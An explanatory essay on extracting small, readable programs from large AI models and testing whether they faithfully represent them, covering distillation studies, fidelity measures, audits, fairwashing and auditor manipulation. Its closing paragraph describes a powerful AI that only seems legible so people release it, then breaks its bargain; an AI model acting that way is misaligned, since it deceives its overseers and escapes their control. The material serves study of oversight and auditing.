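People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but with the sentence they did little better than guessing. When they were very confident in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

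People's ratings of an explanation can match how well they perform with it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about teams of agents more accurately with a new kind of explanation and also rated it more highly. But ratings can't replace a test, which would be easy to run for the milling machine. The manufacturer could ask buyers who have talked to the narrator to predict the program's next price for several new offers, then compare their predictions with what the program does.

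### Learning from examples

A manufacturer might show buyers some past negotiations instead of the rules. What buyers learn would then depend on how they generalize. They might look for the most similar past case and expect the same action, or work out what the seller wants and predict from that.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people predict an agent's actions both by copying what it did in similar cases and by inferring its goal. They showed 147 people examples of an agent's behaviour and asked them to predict its actions in nine new situations. One agent chose drug treatments for simulated HIV patients, under disguised names. For this agent, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases, and only one participant described inferring a goal. The other agent moved around a grid of coloured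 squares. For that agent, 27% described inferring a goal, such as reaching a blue square, and 15% described copying actions. The remaining descriptions were too vague to classify.

In the medical task, people did better with examples chosen to suit copying (45% right) than with examples chosen to reveal the agent's goal (33%). Guessing would give 25%. On the grid, the choice of examples made no significant difference, but people who inferred a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who copied actions. Both groups were small, and people chose their own approach, so those who inferred a goal may have been better at the task anyway.

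Either approach could mislead a buyer of the milling machine. If every past buyer raised the offer by hundreds of euros, someone who copies them will also raise it by more than necessary. Someone who looks for a goal may decide that the seller wants cash quickly and offer €8,400, paid immediately. The program will reject this offer because it has no goal and its rules don't cover payment dates.

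## What simplification costs in capability

A small agent extracted from a large model may be easy to understand but do its task worse than the source, which is a loss of capability. It may also act differently from the source, which is a loss of fidelity. Unless developers want to remove a dangerous skill, they would like to preserve both capability and fidelity. These goals often conflict, because correcting the source's mistakes makes the agent more capable but less faithful to the source.

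### A better seller and a worse copy

Suppose the sales model accepts any offer from a buyer who mentions bankruptcy. Out of 100 messages, five come from such buyers, each offering €7,000 for a machine worth €8,500 to the manufacturer. A program that copies everything except this concession matches the model on 95 messages and avoids a loss of 5 × €1,500 = €7,500. Adding a rule for bankruptcy would raise fidelity to 100% and bring the loss back.

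Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and traces it to a 2004 critique by Zhou. For a model that answers questions, accuracy is measured like fidelity, but against the correct answers instead of the source's. Wherever the source is wrong, the student cannot match both. Zhou and Bewley both conclude that developers should pick one goal instead of looking for a compromise. Developers who plan to replace the source should maximize accuracy and ignore fidelity. Those who plan to keep the source and study it should do the opposite, because a student that outperforms the source hides the source's faults.

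The dilemma is worse for agents. There is usually no list of correct actions, only a total reward, and two policies can earn the same reward by acting in completely different ways. Fidelity also depends on whether one measures it in the situations the source reaches, those the student reaches, or a chosen set of important ones. In earlier work, Bewley and others copied car-driving policies into decision trees. Medium-sized trees avoided crashes about twice as well as the largest trees, although the largest were more than 99.9% accurate on test data.

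The two measures also diverged in a power-grid experiment. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural policy to prevent overloads on a simulated grid with 14 substations, mainly by changing how equipment is connected. They copied it into a decision tree with 100 leaves (end points that each specify an action) and into a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees. Each controller ran the grid in 100 test episodes of up to three weeks.

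| Controller | Nodes | Agreement with the source | Mean reward | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural source | – | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

Both copies beat the source, and the forest did no better than the tree despite having nearly a thousand times as many nodes. But the source was not strong. Its training was incomplete and it still chose its actions partly at random, which Dmitruka and Freivalds give as one likely reason why the copies did better. If they are right, making the source always take its top-ranked action might bring some of the same gain without any tree. The source's policy was also unusually easy to compress, because it chose two of the 219 possible actions much of the time.

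The tree would be a poor guide to the source's reasons, because it relied mainly on how the equipment was connected, while the source relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, which researchers can assess by comparing which inputs most affect each model's predictions. The grid tree does much better on external fidelity than on internal fidelity. It also carries a risk that its higher average does not show. In one episode that it completed, it briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit.

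### Measuring simplicity without people

To find out how much capability is lost through simplification, researchers need a way to measure simplicity. Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two substitutes. The time a computer takes to choose one action stands for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the size of the program in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can differ widely for a decision tree, because each decision follows a single path through it. A full tree with 1,023 tests in ten levels needs only ten of them to reach an action.

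A comparison is fair only if all the policies are in the same language. Standard software runs a neural network's multiplications in fast batches and hides them behind a single command, so the measured time and size say little about how much calculation there is. Policies of the same type but very different sizes got almost identical scores this way. Kohler and colleagues therefore *unfold* each policy into plain Python that spells out every operation in order. One of their examples controls a car in a valley whose engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill. From the car's position p and velocity v, the program calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

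push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

When the car is at p = −0.5 and rolling left at v = −0.01, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the program pushes left. If the car is rolling right at the same speed, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the program pushes right. Both times it pushes the car the way it is already moving, which builds up speed. A person can do this arithmetic, but few would see the strategy in the nine numbers.

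The researchers distilled about 40,000 small policies of four types: linear formulas like this one, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and small neural networks. Trees were simpler than neural networks when judged by time, which agrees with studies of human readers. But a neural network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by size.

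Whether simpler policies received less reward depended on the task. On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best compromise between simplicity and reward. On Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalize. But none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs in this version. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

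These measures are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but they don't account for meaning. For example, renaming an input from "s[0]" to "position" makes a program larger in bytes but easier to read.

### Pruning a tree and checking the score

Developers can also shrink a tree after extracting it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and remove a few nodes at a time, on the assumption that rarely used nodes matter least. Their most successful method works as follows:

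1. Run the tree on the task and count how often it visits each node.
2. Propose removing a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the pruned tree and calculate its average return, meaning the total reward per episode.
4. Keep the edit if the return passes a *non-inferiority test*, which checks that it has not fallen too far. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action, then repeat from step 1.

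The method stops when it can accept no further removals. It records every accepted edit and its effect, so a reader can see how it produced the small tree.

To pass the test, the pruned tree must reach

minimum return = min(max(previous return − allowed drop, floor), ceiling)

The floor is the lowest return the developer will ever accept. The ceiling is the original tree's return minus one allowed drop, which keeps an unusually good result from making the next test too strict.

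For example, if the original tree's return is 200, the allowed drop is 10 and the floor is 160, then the ceiling is 190. If the current tree scores 185, the next one must score at least 175. If the current tree scores 165, the floor applies and the next one must score at least 160. If it scores 210, the ceiling applies and the next one must score at least 190. Small losses can therefore add up to 40 points below the original return, but a single edit can lower the score by more than 10 only when the current tree scores above 200.

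This test is weaker than the one used in medical trials, where the term comes from. Researchers there usually require the whole confidence interval to lie above the limit, while Ringer and Tokic compare only averages. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 100 and each average comes from 100 episodes. The 95% interval around the score of 178 then runs from about 158 to 198, so the tree's true average could easily be below 175. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take more than 4,000 episodes for a single edit. Because the method also tries many edits, some harmful ones will pass by luck.

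The table shows several stages of pruning a tree for LunarLander with continuous controls, where a return of 200 counts as solving the task.

| Leaves | Mean return | Standard deviation | Share of the source's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 | 70.4% |

Reducing the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the return by 13%, but the smaller tree still solved the task. Oddly, the tree with 116 leaves did much worse than the one with 32. Pruning from 116 leaves to 32 may have removed some harmful branches, but the returns vary so much that chance may explain part of the difference.

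On harder tasks, much of the capability was lost before pruning began. The first tree for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, scored 1,815, compared with 3,917 for its source, and the first tree for the half-cheetah scored 5,023, compared with 8,898. On the easier cart-pole task, the first tree scored 488 out of 500, and the last pruning step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without hurting performance.

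The test measures only return, so it doesn't limit how much the tree's behavior can differ from the source's. This is fine for a manufacturer that cares about average proceeds. But a concession to buyers who mention bankruptcy would probably be on a rarely visited branch, and pruning starts with those branches. An inspector would want to accept an edit only if the tree still agreed with the source on both rare and common messages.

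### Tasks that take a person a day

Balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft are small tasks by the standards of current language models. METR, which tests AI models, measures their abilities by *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original measurements showed the horizon of leading models doubling every four months, and its November update added tasks that would take people far longer. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the earlier set of tasks. None of the readable trees and programs described so far could attempt a programming task that takes a skilled person a day. They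 use a few numbers to choose from a short list of actions, while a day of programming involves writing code, finding faults and changing plans. Networks trained to be readable from the start don't close the gap either, because their sparse weights require much more computation.

A long time horizon doesn't mean that models can do everything a person does in that time. METR points out that the tasks in that earlier set come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that, unlike most jobs, they are self-contained and have clear goals. Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

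The hours a person needs for a task also don't measure how simple a program for it could be. A few lines of code can multiply a pair of thousand-digit numbers, which would take a person weeks by hand. But nobody has written a short, readable program that is good at recognizing a friend's face, even though people do it in a moment. A long time horizon therefore doesn't show that haggling over a milling machine requires a large model. It does show that success at LunarLander is weak evidence about whether a readable agent could do the rest of the sales model's work, such as interpreting a service history or drafting a contract.

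### Rudin's objection

If a small agent matches a large model, it is unclear why anyone should keep the large one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. A less faithful explanation is wrong in some cases. If it is right 90% of the time, people can't tell whether the case in front of them belongs to the other 10%. They also have two models to check for faults instead of one.

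Rudin argues that simple models are not generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful, named quantities. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, relies on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes is equally accurate. The longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typo, about 73% of forms will have at least one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

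On this view, the manufacturer should try to build a simple seller directly, and if the four rules sell as well as the large model, it should stop using the model. It could still use a large model to discover the rules, since Rudin accepts opaque models as a step towards simple ones. The power-grid tree came about this way, after a neural policy had explored the possible actions.

Rudin's argument is strongest when the faithful explanation is also short, but it may not be. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method for converting a neural network into a list of rules that always gives the network's answer. The complete list can therefore replace the network, though it may be too long for people to read. A shorter selection from the list is easier to understand, but it agrees with the network less often and is slightly less accurate.

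A small agent may also match the source model in only one narrow task. For example, the four rules could set the price while the large model answers technical questions and arranges delivery. Rudin would then be partly right, because the rules would have replaced the model for setting prices. But if a buyer offers €8,000 and a used lathe, someone or something has to decide whether rule 2 covers the offer. If the large model decides, the negotiation again depends on a step that the buyer can't inspect.

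Alternatively, people can keep using the large model for the task and use the small agent to understand it. Bewley compares such an agent to a scientific instrument, which should display its uncertainties and isn't expected to replace the large model. Even an imperfect agent can be useful if people check the predictions they draw from it against the large model, as the OpenAI researchers did when a circuit led them to predict that long lists would cause the whole network to make mistakes.

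Without such a check, a guide can do harm. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race except through correlated facts such as age and criminal history. So an inspector who finds a rule about the buyer's country in a tree extracted from the sales model should send the sales model pairs of messages that differ only in the country, and see whether the price changes.

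## Testing whether the extracted agent represents its source

A buyer or inspector can test a single suspicion by sending the sales model two messages that differ only in the buyer's country. To rely on the four rules more widely, they need to know in which situations conclusions drawn from the rules hold for the large model. The easiest tests need only a record of the model's answers, but they establish fairly little. The most demanding tests need access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have.

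### Average agreement

Most researchers report fidelity as average agreement, which shows how well the extracted agent matches its source in situations like those tested. A high score means little, however, if the source hardly varies its behaviour. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied game-playing policies into decision trees and other simple models, using 1,000 recorded games for each policy. One of their three Ms. Pac-Man policies took the same action throughout its recorded games, so a rule that always took that action, regardless of the maze, would match it perfectly in those games.

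A measure called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the model and the program would agree if each kept its own mix of actions but chose without regard to the situation. Suppose the sales model rejects 90 of 100 offers. A program that rejects everything agrees with it 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. A program that also rejects 90 offers and agrees with the model on 96 of the 100 has a chance agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so its kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.78.

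### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the program and the source agree on every one of n random cases. If they really disagree at a rate p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 3,000 cases, the disagreement rate is therefore below about 0.1%. But a difference that appears once in 100,000 cases has a 97% chance (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰) of never appearing in the sample. It would take about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

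The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If the 3,000 messages come from 500 negotiations, and the program tends to match either all of a negotiation or none of it, the evidence is closer to 500 cases and the limit rises to 0.6%.

Testing also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful once people have a reason to look for exceptions. Perhaps one message in 100,000 mentions bankruptcy today, but many more will once buyers learn that the sales model makes concessions to people who mention it. And if the extracted agent is a small neural copy, it may have picked up a trait through subliminal learning that the test messages don't reveal.

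### Counting what disagreements cost

A test can give more weight to situations in which a mistake is expensive:

weighted agreement = stakes in the situations where the two agree ÷ stakes in all situations

Of the two one-test trees for the milling machine seller in the discussion of VIPER, the one that matches the source more often covers less of the stakes. The tree that tests the size of the offer matches the source on 95% of messages but covers only 68% of the stakes, while the tree that tests whether the buyer mentioned a rival matches on 60% of messages and covers 97% of the stakes.

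Weighting makes the score less certain, because a few expensive cases dominate it. A rough guide to how many equally weighted cases the sample is worth is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

For the 100 messages in that example, the answer is 23. *Think Before You Distill* (2026) describes a way to repair robot-control models after compression, and the same difficulty arises in its training. The method gives more weight to states where the compressed model is more vulnerable, but caps the weights so that extreme states don't dominate. A cap would also make a test score more stable, but it would understate the worst mistakes.

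The weights also depend on who would bear the loss. The weights above measure the manufacturer's lost proceeds. A buyer would care more about being promised a price that the model then refuses, and an inspector might care most about differences between groups of buyers. A good score under the manufacturer's weights therefore gives the buyer and the inspector no assurance about the errors that matter to them.

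### Letting the extracted agent act

All of these scores can be computed from situations that the source itself reached. In a stricter test, based on DAgger's procedure, the extracted agent negotiates while the tester queries the source at every step for the action it would have taken.

*Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to a fast network that stood in for a climate simulator while AI agents learned emissions policies. High accuracy on test data doesn't guarantee that agents will learn the same policies from the network as from the simulator, because small errors can compound. The researchers therefore ran the simulator on 1,000 emissions paths that the agents had produced in training. The network's errors on these paths were small, and it ranked the policies in much the same order as the simulator did. The paper acknowledges that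 this is not a formal guarantee.

For language-model agents, *SOD* (2026) measures the gap between a student's and a teacher's word probabilities separately for each step of a task. The gap tends to grow as errors accumulate. As it grows, the method gives the teacher's guidance less weight, on the grounds that it is less reliable in situations the teacher would not have created. Testers face the same problem when the program has made an offer that the sales model would never make, because the model's choice of next move may then be weak evidence of its normal behaviour.

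Testers can have the extracted program and the source model each negotiate from the start with the same simulated buyers, then compare the final prices and the share of talks that end in a sale. This shows whether the results match, even if the steps differ. Similar averages can still hide large differences for individual buyers, so testers should also compare the results for each buyer.

### Searching for disagreement

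Random tests consist mostly of ordinary messages. An auditor can instead try offers of €8,499 and €8,500, raises of €1, and facts that no rule mentions, such as a bankruptcy. Software can help find such cases. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that evolves starting situations to bring out varied behaviour in a policy, and a similar method could search for situations in which two policies behave differently.

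One disagreement proves that the program doesn't always match the source. A search that finds none is hard to interpret unless the same kind of search has found differences known to exist.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a search in this way. They trained eight models on data from a large trial of stroke patients to predict either death alone or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using a tool that returned only the model's predictions. In each audit, it had to write a formula that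 reproduced the model and list the model's problems. Liu and Yang set the scoring rules before they trained any model.

The formulas were very faithful to the models. On patients from a later period, they accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for formulas that an analyst had fitted. They did best on the simplest models, logistic regressions (99.5%), and worst on neural networks (94.1%). But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's formulas, which made them too long to work through at a glance.

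Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so it found 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. It missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

The formulas' faithfulness could not have established this. The models' outputs are log-odds, a scale on which a shift of −1 turns a risk of 50% into 27%. Suppose the outputs have a variance of 2.25 and a formula reproduces them exactly, except that it leaves out the flaw, a shift of −1 that affects 6% of patients. Its average squared error is 0.06, so it still accounts for 1 − 0.06 ÷ 2.25 = 97.3% of the variation.

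Astra also reported many problems that were false or trivial. Of the 1,089 reported problems that software could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these failures described something real but small, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. An inspector would have to test each report with further queries. The task was also easier than auditing a sales model, because the prompt named the three kinds of problem, most of the flaws were large, and the models had only 25 inputs. People who knew the kinds of flaw wrote a script that found all 24.

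### Agreement on reasons

Suppose the sales model and the program both accept €8,600 from a buyer who mentions a cheaper rival. Without the sentence about the rival, the program still accepts because the offer is above €8,500. If the model now counters with a higher price, the two had accepted the original offer for different reasons.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used this kind of test to find out when an open model can help explain a closed one. The researchers, who work at Meta, compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about short passages. None of the models was an extracted agent, since nobody had trained one to copy another for this purpose. For each question, the researchers measured how strongly a model favoured one answer, as log-odds ℓ. They then removed one sentence at a time:

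influence of a sentence = ℓ(full text) − ℓ(text without the sentence)

The score for each pair of models was r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line formula could predict from the other's. The median was 0.718 for the answers but 0.451 for the influence of sentences. Random noise doesn't explain the difference, because repeated runs of the same model gave an r² of at least 0.913 for influence.

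Part of the gap arises because good models tend to agree on which answer is correct. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were much closer, at 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for influence. When the researchers kept only questions that both models had answered correctly, the models agreed more about influence than about how strongly to favour the answer. Agreement on answers is therefore weak evidence that models share the same reasons, but it doesn't mean that their reasons differ.

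Similar internals were also weak evidence. The open models' attention patterns were nearly the same (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention barely predicted which sentences influenced another model's answer (0.002).

A stand-in's behavior can sometimes show when to trust it. Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, correctly identified the sentence in the passage that most influenced GPT-4o on 82% of the questions in the third where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer. It did so on 47% of the other questions, and guessing would be right 29% of the time.

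### Intervening inside the source

Testers with access to the weights can check whether the source depends on the steps that its simple version describes. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) distinguishes surrogates that imitate only a model's outputs from those that also reflect its internal structure. Its own surrogate, which treats a language model's internal states as arguments for and against a claim, matched up to 97% of a Llama model's true-or-false decisions. This percentage measures only agreement on answers, and even perfect agreement can come from a different method, as the transcoder with a lookup table showed.

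Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, published in May, set a standard that combines both kinds of evidence. The models they studied receive a table in which some rows have labels, such as patients with known diagnoses, and predict the missing labels. The researchers looked for a simple rule that describes how each model reaches its prediction. They count a rule as a faithful surrogate if it meets four conditions:

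1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its choices agree with the model's on new cases, with a kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

The rule for the model TabPFNv2 is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by how much attention each row receives in layer 9, and it met the standard on 40 of 49 datasets. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the network's internal representations of the rows with each label and picks the label whose average is nearest. It met the standard on 43. A voting rule for a third model, Mitra, had a correlation of 0.89 but missed the accuracy condition, with a gap of 4.5 points.

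When the researchers forced layer 9 of TabPFNv2 to attend to all rows equally, the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what it would get by always choosing the most common label. This shows that the model depends on the attention pattern, though later layers may also contribute. The rules also predicted weaknesses. As expected if TabPFNv2 takes a vote, putting wrong labels on the rows that receive the most attention misled it.

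These rules can't replace the networks, because they need the networks' attention or representations as input. The four conditions are still a useful template for testing an extracted agent, although none of them gives extra weight to rare, serious mistakes. A manufacturer that rents its sales model through an online service could test at most the first three, because the fourth requires access to the network.

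### Comparing the result with noise

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many methods for explaining AI models produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. In one experiment, simple classifiers used the internal activity of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. They did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights, so the result was not evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

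The remedy is a *null comparison*, which applies the same method to a case where there is nothing to find. For the milling machine, testers could shuffle the sales model's answers among the messages, extract rules from the shuffled records and score those rules on new messages with shuffled answers. After repeating this many times, they would calculate

p-value = (1 + shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one) ÷ (1 + all shuffled runs)

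Suppose the real rules agree with the model 90% of the time, and the best of 20 shuffled runs scores 88%. The p-value is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, so the rules have probably captured some link between messages and answers. But most of the 90% comes from the model's frequent refusals, which the shuffled records preserve.

### Two programs that fit the same records

A null comparison can show that a program reflects something real, but several programs may pass it, as with the two versions of rule 3. Statisticians say that an explanation is not *identifiable* when the available evidence can't determine which of several explanations is right.

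Suppose the sales model gives a trade discount to anyone who provides a company name or a tax number. Every trade buyer in the records provided both, and every private buyer provided neither. Program A gives the discount for a company name, and Program B gives it for a tax number.

| The buyer provides | Program A | Program B | Sales model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | discount | discount | discount |
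| Neither | no discount | no discount | no discount |
| Company name only | discount | no discount | discount |
| Tax number only | no discount | discount | discount |

Both programs match the records perfectly, as does the correct program, which accepts either item. Preferring shorter programs would rule out the correct one and leave no way to choose between the other two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for a small network with two internal pathways, each of which can produce the output on its own.

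Two more queries, one with only a company name and one with only a tax number, are enough to identify which candidate program fits the source. In general, if at least one candidate fits the source exactly, adding queries can reduce the number that do but cannot increase it. Until testers find queries that distinguish the remaining candidates, they should report all of them instead of picking one.

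Even checking every situation that can arise may not be enough if the environment later changes. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural policies on the same data and used software to find those that behaved identically in every situation they could reach. Some of these relied on different inputs. When the researchers changed the environment, combinations of the policies were more robust than single ones, so the policies must no longer have all behaved alike.

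*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes identifiability problems from other sources of error, such as small samples, a form of explanation that can't fit the source, and measuring something other than what the claim is about. An example of the last is fitted preferences that predicted a model's choices but not how hard it worked.

### Choosing a flattering program

When several programs fit, a manufacturer can choose the one that makes it look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this name to promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They demonstrated it with a program that searches for short lists of rules that minimize

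(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision, and a larger β makes the search favour rule lists that look fairer. One source model, which predicted whether people had a high income, had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The search found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On data about reoffending, halving the gap reduced agreement more, and the best list agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time.

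A program can agree with the sales model on most decisions without reproducing the model's gap between local and foreign buyers. Suppose the model gives a discount to 60% of 200 local buyers and 40% of 200 foreign buyers. A program that copies every decision, except that it also gives the discount to 40 more foreign buyers, gives it to 60% of both groups. It has no gap, but it still agrees with the model on 360 of the 400 buyers, or 90%.

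Later work found that such programs are hard to expose. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) built surrogates that were at most half as unfair as their sources. On three of four datasets, these surrogates agreed with their sources more than 90% of the time. They also did about as well on people they had not been designed for, so fresh test cases alone would not have revealed the manipulation. The researchers suggest measuring the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. If programs that match the sales model 90% of the time have gaps anywhere from 0 to 25 points, we can infer little about the model's gap from a program that has none.

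A firm can also choose which explanation to give. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a rejected loan applicant who is truthfully told that a higher income and two more years of work would have led to acceptance, but not that being a man would have too. They found that auditors could rarely detect such selection even with full access to the procedure, because ordinary variation between explanations was often larger than the effect of choosing among them. They recommend fixing standard procedures in advance rather than trying to catch manipulation afterwards.

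### Who should choose the test cases

The manufacturer should not choose the test cases alone, since it could pick ones that suit its program. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work in which a selected sample that stayed close to the original data made a biased model look fair.

The manufacturer also should not know which cases an auditor will use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This made the problem look smaller without a general system for removing scams.

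Very few false answers can change the result of an audit. If 400 cases are split equally between two groups, changing two answers hides one percentage point of unfairness. Auditors can try to catch this by including cases whose true answers they already know, perhaps because they asked earlier as ordinary customers. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of detection as

1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)ᵏ

where m of the n answers are false, k is the number of known cases, and q is the chance that the provider can't recognize a known case. With 20 known cases that the provider can't recognize, an auditor has about a 10% chance of detecting two false answers among 400, but an 88% chance of detecting 40. The researchers' protocol therefore makes the provider answer a much larger set of cases and uses cryptography to let the auditor read some of the answers without revealing which. A provider that wants to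 hide unfairness must then falsify many more answers. With a sales model that answers partly at random, a single changed answer would prove nothing, so the auditor would have to compare answers over repeated runs.

For the milling machine, these findings suggest dividing the work between the manufacturer, an independent auditor and buyers. The manufacturer first commits to a program. The auditor then draws a random sample of real messages, because only random cases support a limit such as 0.1%. Buyers add the cases that could hurt them most, and the auditor reports these separately, since buyers might pick odd cases to make the program look bad. The auditor fixes the scoring rules beforehand. The test messages go through the same channel as those from real buyers, so that neither the manufacturer nor the model can treat them differently. This would make manipulation harder but not impossible.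 *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

### What to repeat after an update

Any result that depends on the source's answers or internals may become outdated when the manufacturer changes the sales model's weights, instructions or tools, or changes the model that picks facts out of messages. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

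Results about the program alone remain valid as long as the program stays the same, even if the model changes. For example, a program with the same four rules will still never sell the machine for less than €8,500. After a change to either the program or the model, testers have to repeat the comparisons of answers, the simulated negotiations, the search for disagreements and the tests of reasons. They should rerun the cases where the program and the model used to disagree and add new ones, because the manufacturer may have adjusted the program or the model to the old cases.

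Testers can easily miss a change if their sample is small. They need about 2,200 separate messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 95% to 93%. A program can also keep its score when its source changes. The flattering surrogates from 2021, for example, agreed about as well with other models as with the ones they were built for.

Tests of the internals may need to be adapted before anyone can repeat them on a new version of the model. In the first version of Mitra, the voting rule uses the attention in layer 9, but in version 1.1 it uses layer 12. Testers who examined layer 9 again in version 1.1 would be studying the wrong part of the network.

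## Negotiating through an extracted agent

Even a program that has passed every fidelity test can't make the sales model keep a promise. Suppose the program agrees that the sales model will ship the milling machine within two weeks and arrange free repairs for a year, but the manufacturer wants payment before the buyer can find out whether the model will do so. If buyers can't tell which sellers keep such promises, honest and dishonest sellers receive the same offers, and the dishonest ones save the cost of the repairs. Sellers then gain nothing by being honest, and their promises are worth little. A readable counterpart of the sales model could help by letting buyers pay only the sellers that will deliver.

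Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar argument about a far more dangerous bargain, in which people release a powerful AI in return for a share of the resources it will later control. People have a reason to release a legible AI if they can see that it would keep the bargain, but the AI gains more by only seeming legible, because it can then go free without sharing anything. Suppose people guess that there is a 50% chance that the AI will hand over half of everything. On average they would get a quarter, and they might accept if they expect worse from the next AI. But they would then release the AI whether it was honest or treacherous, and a treacherous one would end up with twice as much. The AI benefits from being honest only if their decision depends on what it will really do. Understanding most of the AI may not be enough, since a plan to cheat could be in the part they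 don't understand.

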